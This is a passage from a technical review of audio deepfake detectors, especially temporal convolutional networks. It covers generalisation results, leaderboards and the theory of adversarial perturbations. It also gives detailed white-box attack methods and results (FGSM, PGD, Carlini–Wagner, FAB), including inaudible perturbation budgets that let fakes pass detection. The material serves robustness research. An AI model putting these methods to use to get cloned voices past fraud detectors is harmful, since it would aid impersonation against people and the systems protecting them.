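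A model with a fifth module instead of wider dilations was almost the same size, at 0.35 million parameters, but its EER was 5.31%, against 3.75% with the wider dilations. Extra parameters alone therefore do not guarantee an improvement. The comparison slightly favours wide dilations, but the models also differ in depth, and results vary enough between training runs to make either figure doubtful.

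Training made a much larger difference in one of the two networks. Hua and colleagues trained on ASVspoof 2019 and tested on ASVspoof 2015, whose synthesis methods are older. Res-TSSDNet, which has no dilation, went from an EER of 1.64% on the 2019 test set to 42.52% on the 2015 one. They then retrained it with mixup, a method that blends pairs of training recordings and their labels:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

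Here x₁ and x₂ are two recordings, y₁ and y₂ are their labels, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7 and only the first recording is bona fide, the network is trained to score the blend as 70% bona fide. This makes it less likely to draw abrupt, overconfident distinctions from quirks of the training set. With the strongest mixup setting, Res-TSSDNet's EER fell to 1.95% on the 2015 data and rose only to 2.16% on the 2019 data.

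Architecture mattered about as much as mixup in this experiment. Without mixup, Inc-TSSDNet had an EER of 3.29% on the 2015 data, and 2.16% with the wider dilations. Its parallel dilated branches may generalise better than Res-TSSDNet's plain residual blocks, but the two networks also differ in other ways. Res-TSSDNet reached the same level with mixup alone, without dilation.

Hua and colleagues found that training on two-second clips made detection worse, and Xiao, Dang and Das (2025) found in *RawTFNet* that short clips also hurt at test time. RawTFNet is a small convolutional detector with separate branches for time and frequency. Its EER was above 10% on clips shorter than two seconds and about 5% on clips of two to four seconds. Its training clips were about four seconds long, so the shortest test clips differed from them as well as containing less information.

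Xiao and colleagues also removed each branch in turn. Without the time branch, the EER on ASVspoof 2021's telephone-style recordings rose from 5.05% to 7.08%, and without the frequency branch it rose to 6.91%. Patterns in time helped about as much as patterns in frequency. But the time branch's filters are only three steps wide, so this is not evidence that long dilations help.

A detector can also do well using almost none of the recording. In *Voice biometric system security design and analysis of countermeasures for replay attacks*, Chettri built a convolutional network for detecting replays that performed comparably to the winner of the ASVspoof 2017 challenge. An analysis of its decisions suggested that it relied heavily on the first few milliseconds of each test recording. A good benchmark score therefore does not prove that a network has learned anything about the rhythm or intonation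 of speech.

The most favourable recent evidence for modelling time comes from a recurrent network. In *Trajectory Dynamics in Self-Supervised Learning Latent Space for Audio Deepfake Detection*, Andrade Weber (2026) used a large pretrained speech encoder to extract a set of features every 20 milliseconds, then trained an LSTM on 2,580 bona fide recordings to predict each set from the earlier ones. Speech that the LSTM predicted badly counted as suspicious. The comparison method averaged the features over each clip, which discards their order, and measured how far that average lay from the average for bona fide speech.

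On ASVspoof 2021, the LSTM did worse than the averages, with an equal error rate (EER) of 1.88% against 0.98%. On MLAAD-EN, a collection of English fakes from more than 140 synthesis systems, it did much better, at 5.71% against 22.86%. It also did better on Deepfake-Eval-2024, which contains fakes from social media, at 30.35% against 52.52%.

Andrade Weber attributes the gains to timing patterns that the human body imposes on speech. However, the two detectors compared differ in more than their use of time, because the baseline measures distance from one average, which is a crude way to detect fakes. A classifier trained with labelled spoofs on averaged features from the same encoder reached 33.36% on Deepfake-Eval-2024. The LSTM's advantage over that classifier is three percentage points, compared with 22 over the baseline, although the LSTM was trained without labelled spoofs. Predicting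 the next 20 milliseconds may also depend mainly on the last few steps, so the result is stronger evidence for modelling time in general than for using a long context.

### Small detectors on current leaderboards

By 2025, the strongest detectors used self-supervised front ends. These are large speech encoders trained first on unlabelled recordings, often by predicting hidden parts of the audio, and later to detect fakes. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) set up a public leaderboard that compares these detectors with smaller ones on 14 test sets, including several ASVspoof editions, the ADD challenges, internet recordings of celebrities, and audio rebuilt by neural compression software.

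The leaderboard reports an average EER, with a separate threshold for each test set, and a pooled EER, with one threshold for all recordings. It ranks detectors by pooled EER, which is closer to real use because an operator does not know which dataset a caller resembles, but which gives more weight to larger test sets. The two measures can rank detectors differently. In the July 2026 results in *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), RawTFNet had a lower average EER than AASIST, 32.8% against 34.4%, but a higher pooled EER, 39.9% against 32.8%.

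On either measure, small convolutional detectors were far behind. AASIST, RawGAT-ST, RawTFNet and RawNet2 were all among the bottom seven of 28 systems. AASIST had an EER of 0.83% on ASVspoof 2019, but 43% on the celebrity recordings and 51% on the neurally compressed audio. Teffic-Audio, which has 590 million parameters and a self-supervised front end, came first with a pooled EER of 1.45%. No system on the list is identified as a TCN, though several companies have not published their designs.

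Some of the leaderboard's results have changed. Speech DF Arena (2025) revised the pooled EER of Whispeak, a commercial detector, from 3.00% to 8.06%. RawNet2's EER on ASVspoof 2019 was 4.59% in the paper by Dowerah and colleagues but 33.04% in the 2026 results, which suggests that the two tests used different versions of the model or that one of them had an error. RawNet2's last place is therefore unreliable, but the broader gap between small and large detectors does not depend on it.

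The original ranking does not separate the effect of the front end from that of the training data. Dowerah and colleagues used most of the open detectors as released, trained only on ASVspoof 2019. Lin and colleagues retrained several kinds of detector on a much broader collection. They balanced the spoofing methods, added more real speech, and altered clips with noise, echoes, filters and compression.

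| Encoder | Pooled EER on the leaderboard | Pooled EER after broader training |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST, 0.3 million parameters | 32.8% | 15.7% |
| WavLM Base, about 100 million | 33.5% | 9.4% |
| XLS-R, about 300 million | 16.1% | 6.1% |
| Teffic-Audio's encoder, about 590 million | Not tested with narrow training | 1.5% |

WavLM and XLS-R are self-supervised speech encoders. Their retrained versions also have different final layers from the leaderboard versions, so only the AASIST row keeps roughly the same architecture. Broader training halved AASIST's error, to about the level of a detector a thousand times its size trained only on ASVspoof 2019. The large encoders still had clearly lower error than AASIST when given the same broad training. Some of the training data came from the official training sets of the benchmarks in the test, so all the retrained results look better than they would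 on entirely new recordings.

Broader training lowered AASIST's EER on the celebrity recordings from 43.0% to 2.2%, but raised it on ASVspoof 2019 from 0.83% to 16.2%. Teffic-Audio still had an EER of 0.24% on ASVspoof 2019 after the same training. AASIST's 300,000 parameters may be too few to handle so many conditions at once. If so, a TCN the size of Res2TCNGuard would probably have the same problem, though nobody has published a test of this.

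The audio alterations were the most valuable part of Teffic-Audio's training. Without them, the pooled EER was 5.4%. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) likewise found that how developers create training data affects accuracy in real use more than model size does.

### TCNs behind pretrained encoders

Temporal convolutions are now used mainly in small networks placed after a self-supervised encoder. In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) put a single block of one-dimensional convolution after WavLM, whose weights they left unchanged. They averaged the block's output over time and passed it to a simple classifier. The detector, trained and tested on separate partitions of ASVspoof 5, had a pooled EER of 8.52%. Its EER was below 8% for most spoofing methods but above 20% for two.

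Taylor and colleagues also found that the speech sounds with the most influence on the detector's decisions changed with the spoofing method. The influence of vowels and hissing sounds such as "s" and "f" varied most. This variation is consistent with the poor results on unfamiliar datasets. However, a single convolutional block is a very reduced form of TCN, and WavLM combines information from across the whole clip before the block receives it.

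Su, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing*, used a network closer to the standard design to find fake segments inside real recordings. It has three residual convolutions with filters of width five and dilations of 1, 2 and 4, again after an unchanged WavLM encoder. If each is a single convolution, the receptive field is 1 + 4 × 7 = 29 steps of 20 milliseconds, or just under 0.6 seconds. The network scores every step, and its EER counts errors on steps instead of whole clips.

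With features from WavLM's sixth layer, the EER was 9.8% on PartialSpoof, the dataset used for training. It rose to 41% on both parts of LlamaPartialSpoof, a newer English collection, and to 57% on a Chinese dataset. No tested version, whichever layer it used, had an EER below 35% on the other datasets.

Part of the problem was that the network treated joins in the audio as signs of forgery. When Su and colleagues inserted real speech into real recordings, the false-alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 25.6%. Training on such harmless edits lowered it to 5.5%, but the rate of missed synthetic speech rose from 9.0% to 22.3% at the threshold chosen for each detector during development. At a stricter threshold, which allowed only 1% false alarms on the development data, the training still reduced false alarms on harmless edits, without a clear increase in missed fakes.

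Temporal convolutions are well suited to locating fake segments because the task requires a decision at every moment. *LENS-DF* (2025) lists them among recent methods for the task but describes a growing use of transformers, which are networks built around attention.

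## Why small changes can move the score

A change of 0.0005 to a single sample has almost no effect on a detector's score. But an attacker who knows the gradient can change all 64,000 samples of a four-second clip so that each change pushes the score in the same direction. This is one of several explanations for adversarial perturbations. Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from image classifiers, so applying them to a TCN requires some derivation.

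### Many small changes in one direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a score that is a plain weighted sum, w·x, with one weight for each sample. Adding a perturbation δ changes this score by w·δ. If no sample may move by more than ε, the attacker does best to move every sample by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then shifts by

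ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

Random changes mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each sample moves up or down by ε, the score typically shifts by ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and ε is 0.0005. Over 64,000 samples, the attacker's changes shift the score by 3.2, while random ones typically shift it by about 0.013. The ratio is √64,000, or about 253. It falls to about 200 if the weights follow a bell curve, and to 40 if only a tenth of a second of the audio has nonzero weights.

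Goodfellow and colleagues saw this difference in a classifier of handwritten digits. The ordinary network misclassified 89% of adversarial images, and two versions trained on images with random changes of the same size misclassified 86% and 90%.

Close to any given recording, a neural network acts like a weighted sum, with its gradient as the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to design an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss J, the error measure that training minimises, and sets the perturbation δ = ε·sign(∇J). They argued that the attack works because networks use nearly linear components, such as ReLU, to make training easier.

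*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear between a normal input and its adversarial version. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. The paper reports that a normal image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This rules out exact linearity between the two images, but the network could still be approximately linear there, since many short linear segments can form a nearly straight line.

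Results on spoofing detectors suggest that the linear approximation holds only over short distances. If the score were linear, doubling ε would double the shift. When Kawa and colleagues doubled ε from 0.0005 to 0.001, FGSM became less effective against SpecRNet and LCNN, another small convolutional detector. LCNN's EER fell from 81% to 71%. An attack that recomputed the gradient over ten steps became more effective as the limit on perturbation size increased.

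The linear account also predicts that longer inputs are easier to attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) tested a close relative of the TCN, with nine one-dimensional convolutions and residual connections but no dilation. Across 85 datasets, FGSM cut its accuracy by 43% on average. The dataset with the shortest series, at 24 steps, was the second hardest to attack, which fits the prediction. But three of the six hardest datasets to attack were simulated, so length was probably not the only reason.

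How much a longer clip increases the possible shift in the score depends on how the weights change with input length. If the average weight stays the same, as Goodfellow and colleagues assumed, doubling the clip's length doubles the possible shift. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) cites later work in which gradients grow only with the square root of the input size, so doubling the length would increase the possible shift by about 40%.

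### Budgets in decibels

The signal-to-noise ratio is 20·log₁₀ of the speech's RMS amplitude divided by the perturbation's. Speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.05 is 100 times as large as a perturbation of 0.0005 at every sample, which gives 40 decibels. An L2 budget of 0.1, or about 0.0004 per sample when spread evenly, gives 42 decibels. The table converts to decibels the six budgets that Kawa and colleagues used for FGSM (L∞) and for the ten-step attack (L2).

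| Budget | SNR for speech at 0.05 | SNR for speech at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.0005 | 40 dB | 26 dB |
| L∞, 0.00075 | 36 dB | 22 dB |
| L∞, 0.001 | 34 dB | 20 dB |
| L2, 0.1 | 42 dB | 28 dB |
| L2, 0.15 | 39 dB | 25 dB |
| L2, 0.2 | 36 dB | 22 dB |

These are minimum values, since an attack does not have to use its whole budget. Saving the perturbed audio as an ordinary 16-bit file would not remove the perturbation, because the file stores samples in steps of about 0.00003 and a change of 0.0005 covers about 16 steps.

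SNR is only a rough guide to what people hear because it averages over the whole clip and all frequencies. If an attacker puts the entire L2 budget of 0.1 into a tenth of a second, the SNR is still 42 decibels over the whole clip, but only 26 decibels within that tenth. Loud sounds also mask quieter ones close to them in time and frequency, so a listener is more likely to notice hiss in a pause than under a vowel.

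Kawa and colleagues also measured mel-cepstral distortion, which indicates how much the overall shape of the spectrum has changed. Among successful attacks, it averaged 4.5 for the L2 budget of 0.2 and 4.2 for the L∞ budget of 0.001. The L2 attack therefore distorted the spectrum slightly more, although its SNR in the table is 2 decibels higher.

### How much a TCN can amplify a change

A layer's gain, or Lipschitz constant, is the largest possible ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input, both measured in the L2 norm. The gain of several layers applied in sequence is at most the product of their individual gains.

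A TCN's residual block computes ReLU(x + F(x)). ReLU cannot enlarge a change, and the shortcut passes on a change in x at full size, so the block's gain is at most 1 plus the gain of F. If each F has a gain of 1, the limit is 2 for one block and 2⁵ = 32 for five. An input change with an L2 norm of 0.1, measured over all time steps and channels, can then grow to at most 3.2. If each F has a gain of 3, the limit for five blocks rises to 4⁵ = 1,024.

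Dilation changes which perturbation a filter amplifies most, but not the maximum amplification. Without dilation, a filter with weights 1 and −1 doubles an input that changes sign at every step. With a dilation of 32, it doubles an input that changes sign every 32 steps. In a waveform at 16,000 samples per second, the first input is a tone at 8,000 hertz and the second is a square wave at 250 hertz.

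("Dilation" has other meanings in this literature. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Architecture Dilation for Adversarial Robustness*, use it for an automated search that attaches a second network to an image classifier. Their results are not evidence about dilated convolutions.)

Pooling matters more, because averaging over ℓ steps has a gain of 1/√ℓ, while taking the maximum has a gain of 1, as Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2022) show in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*. Suppose a five-block TCN runs directly on a waveform of 64,000 samples, and its blocks can amplify an L2 change by at most 32 times. An L∞ budget of 0.0005 allows an L2 change of 0.0005 × √64,000, or about 0.13, which the blocks can raise to about 4. Averaging over all 64,000 steps then reduces this to about 0.016, while maximum pooling leaves the limit at 4. With average pooling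 and fixed gains, the clip length cancels out, so a longer clip does not raise the limit. Low gain does not by itself make a detector safe, because averaging may also shrink the difference between bona fide and spoofed speech.

All these figures are theoretical upper bounds. To reach one, a single perturbation would have to be the worst case for every layer at once, and each branch would have to change the output in the same direction as its shortcut. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) calculated upper bounds for two image classifiers that were about 1,000 times the largest gain they could find numerically. The ratios they observed on real photographs were about 1,000 times smaller still. These comparisons are in energy, so each gap is a factor of about 30 in amplitude.

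*Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform* (2023) notes that calculating the exact gain is NP-hard, so no known method is practical for every large network. Pauli and colleagues calculate a ceiling on the gain by treating each causal convolution as a system with a short memory and analysing the layers together, rather than multiplying their separate worst cases. On small networks, this gave clearly lower ceilings than multiplying did, but those networks had no dilation or residual blocks.

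### The effect of the logarithm

Most spectrogram front ends, including LFCC, take the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, so the effect of a change depends on how loud the band already is.

If the speech in a band has 100 times the amplitude of the perturbation, adding the two in phase raises the band's level by 0.09 decibels. The level rises by 6 decibels if their amplitudes are equal, and by 21 decibels if the perturbation's amplitude is ten times the speech's. A perturbation of equal amplitude and opposite phase can cancel the speech, which drives the logarithm towards minus infinity. Software usually prevents this by adding a small constant c to the energy. For a band with amplitude a, the front end then computes ln(a² + c), whose steepest slope is 1/√c, or 1,000 when c = 10⁻⁶. A ceiling of 32 on the TCN's sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to the sensitivity of the whole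 detector.

The front end adds up the energy of neighbouring frequencies before taking the logarithm, so a small change to a quiet frequency has little effect if a neighbouring frequency is loud. Small changes have more effect in pauses and in bands that are quiet throughout, often the high frequencies. If a perturbation at 40 decibels SNR spreads its power evenly from 0 to 8,000 hertz, and 0.1% of the speech's power lies above 4,000 hertz, the SNR above 4,000 hertz is only 13 decibels.

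The logarithm also makes some budgets impossible to compare. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) adds perturbations directly to selected bands of a logarithmic mel-spectrogram. A change of 0.1 in the natural logarithm changes the energy by about 10%, whether the band is loud or quiet. The corresponding change to the waveform is much smaller in a quiet band, so a budget set on the spectrogram has no fixed equivalent in decibels. A perturbed spectrogram also may not correspond to a real waveform, because neighbouring slices overlap and must be consistent with each other.

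Detectors without a logarithm are still vulnerable. RawNet3, a successor to RawNet2 that takes raw audio, withstood FGSM better than the two LFCC detectors, but a different attack raised its EER to 85%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the front end, since RawNet3 also has 33 times as many parameters as LCNN. RawNet3 may also have resisted FGSM only because its gradient is a poor guide to effective perturbations.

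### Fragile features and faint cues

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. If y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is useful when y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful when that average stays positive even if an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for every input. Some features are useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training does not penalize a model for relying on them, because it rewards only correct predictions on unaltered data.

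To test whether models rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, until a classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled each photograph with that class, so the training set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all photographs from a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from their visible content would misclassify normal images. A network trained on this version still classified 43.7% correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify real images.

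Other perturbations exploit quirks of a particular model's weights. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of an image classifier from different random starts. A perturbation that uses patterns in the data should affect the copies too. With the smallest limit on perturbation size, 64% of successful perturbations barely changed the copies' output, compared with only 0.2% when the limit was eight times as large. Both kinds of perturbation therefore occur, and their shares depend on the size limit. Repeating this test on a spoofing detector would require only a few extra training runs.

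*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that a truly useful feature should also help with other kinds of learning, not just the classification task on which Ilyas and colleagues tested it. This objection concerns how general the features are, and a detector trained for one task can still rely on a pattern that is useful for nothing else.

A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Suppose the direction for spoofed speech overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. Changing each of those 50 features by 0.2 changes the spoofed-speech feature by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability in synthetic settings. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are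 Superposition* (2025), the effect compounds from layer to layer. A small TCN with few channels might be especially prone to it, but that is a guess.

In one respect, the account by Ilyas and colleagues fits spoofing detection better than image classification. An image classifier could in principle rely on features people see, such as the shape of an ear, but a good fake already sounds genuine, so much of the evidence against it is faint. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile features that accompany robust ones from those that are artefacts of a dataset. Spoofing detectors can use such artefacts, as did the replay detector that relied on the first few milliseconds of each recording.

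Other faint cues come from the speech generator. *SONAR* (2025) describes a persistent gap that generators leave at high frequencies. Simple classifiers using only sound above 4,000 hertz had EERs of 26% to 33%, which is weak but much better than chance. If 0.1% of the speech's power lies in that range, speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.05 has an amplitude there of about 0.0016. An attacker's RMS change of 0.0005, concentrated in the same range, would be almost a third as large. For speech at 0.01, the change would be larger than the speech in that range. Such an attack may remove the cue itself, and then no detector that depends on this cue alone could withstand it.

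Timing cues, by contrast, remain in the recording, because a change of 0.0005 per sample cannot lengthen a pause or move the stress to another word, even if the network's measurement of them may still be easy to disturb. This would be a reason to prefer a detector with a long receptive field if training made it use timing, but the earlier results on receptive fields suggest that this is far from certain.

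### What is particular to a TCN

These explanations also apply to detectors other than TCNs. Small changes can add up in any detector that has a gradient, and the logarithm affects any detector whose front end uses one. Fragile features come largely from the training data, so a TCN and a two-dimensional network trained on the same recordings could share them. A TCN differs from other detectors in how it spreads sensitivity over time and frequency.

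A TCN applies the same filters at every moment, and Singla and colleagues found that sharing filters this way can make a classifier easier to attack. In their simplest example, each signal is all zeros except for one sample, which is 1 in the first class and −1 in the second. A fully connected network can place its boundary at a distance of about 1 from each signal. A linear classifier that has to give the same answer wherever the nonzero sample appears can use only the average of the signal. If the signal has n samples, subtracting 1/n from each one brings the average of the first class to zero. The L2 size of that change is only 1/√n, or about 0.004 for 64,000 samples.

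The attack in this example makes the same change at every step. By analogy, a short pattern that disturbs a TCN's filters at one moment might work again whenever the attacker repeats it, and average pooling would add up the effects. This is an inference, because Singla and colleagues proved their result only for linear classifiers and for very wide two-layer networks in a simple case, and their experiments on real data used images. A purely linear TCN with average pooling could not detect spoofing, since the average of almost any audio waveform is close to zero. A real TCN depends on its ReLUs, which respond differently as the speech changes.

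Related attacks exist for other speech systems. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes single perturbations that fool speech-command classifiers across many recordings. *Stop Bugging Me!* (2020) presents a short perturbation designed to be repeated over speech of any length to attack software that transcribes calls. If a repeated perturbation also worked against a TCN spoofing detector, an attacker could prepare it before a call without knowing what the cloned voice would say.

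In a causal network, the score can be more sensitive to some parts of the clip than to others. The last sample can influence only the last output, while an earlier sample can influence every output whose receptive field includes it. With average pooling, changes near the end of the clip therefore tend to have less effect. If the detector uses only the last output, changes further back than its receptive field have no effect.

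The start of the clip is unusual because of the padding. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) found in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness* that attacks on image classifiers put unusually large or small changes near the edges, where the filters overlap the padding. With filters of width three and a small attack budget, the classifier correctly classified 8.5% of images with zero padding and 4.7% to 5.8% with three other kinds. Widening the filters to nine raised accuracy with zero padding to 39.2%, so filter width mattered more than the type of padding. At larger budgets, accuracy fell close to zero in nearly every case.

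These numbers do not apply to a TCN, which pads only the start and whose dilated filters skip the values between their inputs. But padding affects far more of a TCN's output. The earlier five-block example has a 125-step receptive field, so at 10 milliseconds per step, padding affects the outputs for the first 1.24 seconds, almost a third of a four-second clip.

Gavrikov and Keuper also cite evidence that downsampling reduces robustness. If a network keeps every second sample of a 16,000-hertz waveform without smoothing it first, a tone at 7,000 hertz turns into one at 1,000 hertz. A perturbation in a quiet high band can then interfere with a band that normally contains speech. A standard TCN avoids this problem because it keeps every time step, but Res2TCNGuard doesn't avoid it because its encoder repeatedly shortens the time axis before its TCNs.

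Dilation has a milder form of the same weakness. A filter with a dilation of 2 reads every second value, so on a waveform it has the same gain at 1,000 and 7,000 hertz. If it responds to the lower tone, it also responds to the higher one unless an earlier layer has removed it.

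## Attacks with full access to the detector

No published study appears to have used the weights and gradients of a standard TCN spoofing detector to attack it. The closest evidence comes from three networks that also run one-dimensional filters along time. Res-TSSDNet has residual blocks but no dilation, RawNet3 has both, and Inc-TSSDNet has dilated filters in parallel rather than in a deep stack. Attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of all three, although the attack on Inc-TSSDNet may not have used full access. The other results come mostly from two-dimensional networks and graph-based detectors such as AASIST.

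### Three ways to compute a perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced above, adds ε·sign(∇J(x)) to the recording x in a single step, where J is the detector's error. It needs only one gradient calculation, but it works well only if the gradient changes little over the step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

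xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇J(xₖ))).

Here α is the step size, and the clip operation keeps each sample within ε of its original value. With an L2 budget, the attack usually follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and scales the perturbation down if it exceeds the budget.

A larger budget can make FGSM less effective by causing it to overshoot. Suppose that raising one sample increases the detector's error until the change reaches 0.0006, after which the error falls again. With a budget of 0.001, FGSM changes the sample by the full 0.001 and misses the best point. PGD with steps of 0.0001 turns back once it passes 0.0006 and stays close to it.

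Boundary-seeking attacks look for the smallest change that reverses the verdict. Let g(x) be the detector's score minus the threshold, so that g is negative for a fake that the detector rejects. If g were linear near x, the smallest L2 change that brings it to zero would be

δ = −g(x)·∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂².

For example, if g is −2 and the gradient is 0.1 or −0.1 at each of 64,000 samples, the L2 size of this change is about 0.08, or 0.0003 per sample. DeepFool, one of these attacks, takes this step, recalculates and repeats until the verdict changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) minimises

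‖δ‖₂² + c·max(−g(x + δ), −κ),

where c sets the weight given to fooling the detector and κ sets how far past the threshold the attack tries to push the score.

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) also starts from a linear estimate of the boundary, but it keeps pulling the result back towards the original recording:

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − a)(xₖ + ηdₖ) + a(x + ηd).

In this formula, dₖ is the shortest step from the current version to the estimated boundary, and d is the shortest step from the original. The weight a sets how strong the pull is, and η scales both steps. With η = 1 the result would land on the estimated boundary, and a larger η overshoots it.

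### The first tests on spoofing detectors

In *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) carried out the first study of these attacks on spoofing detectors. They built three networks modelled on strong entries in the ASVspoof 2019 challenge: a large LCNN (10 million parameters), a small LCNN (0.51 million) and SENet12 (0.48 million). All three process a logarithmic spectrogram as an image, so they are only distantly related to a TCN.

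The attacks changed the spectrogram, and Liu and colleagues rebuilt a waveform from it using the original recording's phase. The budget ε therefore applies to spectrogram values and does not correspond to a fixed change in each audio sample. They ran PGD from five random starting points and kept the most damaging result.

| Detector | Clean EER | FGSM, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 1 | FGSM, ε = 5 | PGD, ε = 5 |
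|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN, large | 3.9% | 36.5% | 54.4% | 48.5% | 93.1% |
| LCNN, small | 6.2% | 34.7% | 73.6% | 48.4% | 89.8% |
| SENet12 | 6.1% | 24.9% | 62.7% | 51.6% | 87.2% |

At the larger budget, FGSM reduced all three detectors to about chance performance, while PGD largely reversed their scores. The large LCNN withstood PGD better than the small one at ε = 1 but slightly worse at ε = 5, so the larger network was not consistently more robust. At a third budget, ε = 0.1, all EERs stayed at or below 17.4%, even under PGD.

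Five listeners compared 50 pairs of original and perturbed recordings to test whether the perturbations, made with PGD at ε = 5, were audible. For each pair, they heard a reference identical to one of the recordings and chose which recording it resembled more. They were right 48.4% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. If every listener judged every pair, that is 121 correct answers out of 250, which is also consistent with a true rate of about 54%, so the test could have missed a slight ability to hear the difference.

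### Robustness to one attack but not another

Kawa and colleagues changed the waveform directly, which makes their perturbation budgets easier to interpret. They combined the deepfake part of ASVspoof 2021 with WaveFake and the speech from FakeAVCeleb, a collection of fake videos, to cover more than 100 ways of generating fakes. They trained LCNN, SpecRNet and RawNet3 on part of this data, then perturbed the full test set.

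| Attack and setting | LCNN | SpecRNet | RawNet3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.0005 | 81.3% | 96.8% | 21.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.00075 | 76.9% | 93.9% | 21.0% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 70.7% | 87.2% | 21.1% |
| PGD (L2), ε = 0.1 | 95.0% | 98.0% | 31.0% |
| PGD (L2), ε = 0.15 | 97.2% | 98.7% | 45.7% |
| PGD (L2), ε = 0.2 | 97.9% | 99.1% | 55.0% |
| FAB, η = 10 | 63.1% | 68.3% | 74.3% |
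| FAB, η = 20 | 63.2% | 73.9% | 82.7% |
| FAB, η = 30 | 63.2% | 76.1% | 85.5% |

Only the first setting of each attack produced perturbations that the volunteers could not hear, so the highest EERs, such as 99.1% for SpecRNet, come from audible ones. The inaudible perturbations were almost as effective against the two small networks, raising their EERs to 95.0% and 98.0% under PGD.

RawNet3 seems far more robust when judged by FGSM alone, which raised its EER to about 21% at every budget. This lack of change fits the earlier suggestion that the model's gradient is a poor guide for the attack. PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step, raised the EER more as the budget grew. FAB raised it the most, even though at the first setting its successful perturbations changed the shape of the spectrum slightly less than FGSM's did (a mel-cepstral distortion of 2.3 against 2.6).

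It is fairer to compare the detectors by their worst results at the inaudible settings, which are EERs of 95.0% for LCNN, 98.0% for SpecRNet and 74.3% for RawNet3. RawNet3 is still the most robust of the three, but its EER is far worse than chance.

RawNet3 is also the closest of the three to a TCN. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2022) designed it to recognise speakers in *Pushing the limits of raw waveform speaker recognition*, and Kawa and colleagues adapted it to detect fakes. A bank of learned filters converts the waveform into a sequence with one step every 3 milliseconds. Three residual blocks, modelled on the time-delay network ECAPA-TDNN, then process the sequence. *MR-RawNet* (2024) describes them as "Res2Dilated" blocks. Unlike a standard TCN, RawNet3 shortens the sequence between blocks, first by a factor of five and then by three, and pools the result with learned weights. It also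 takes the logarithm of the filter output, so results on it are not evidence about detectors without a logarithm.

These results do not show whether dilation helped, because RawNet3 is also far larger than the other two networks and has a different front end. A version of RawNet3 without dilation, trained and attacked in the same way, would be a better comparison.

### Networks that work directly on the waveform

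Res-TSSDNet is a cleaner test of a detector without a logarithm because its one-dimensional filters take raw audio samples. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, attacked it along with AASIST and RawGAT-ST. They perturbed 600 fakes from the ASVspoof 2019 test data that the detectors had classified correctly, running C&W for 200 steps and PGD for a number of steps set separately for each detector. They left the 600 bona fide recordings unchanged, as an attacker who only wants a fake accepted would.

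The first figure in each attack cell below is the success rate, and the second is the EER.

| Detector | Clean EER | PGD (L∞), ε = 0.005 | PGD (L2), ε = 1 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Res-TSSDNet | 2.2% | 82.5%, 57.5% | 97.8%, 50.1% | 100%, 38.5% |
| AASIST | 1.2% | 94.0%, 61.9% | 94.5%, 49.4% | 95.0%, 46.5% |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.3% | 73.2%, 21.0% | 91.2%, 26.5% | 97.9%, 20.7% |

The EER can understate an attack, as in the last cell for RawGAT-ST, where C&W succeeded with 98% of the fakes but the EER was only 21%. An operator who had already fixed the threshold would have accepted nearly all of the fakes. Most of them must still have scored below most of the bona fide recordings, so a higher threshold chosen after the attack would catch many of them.

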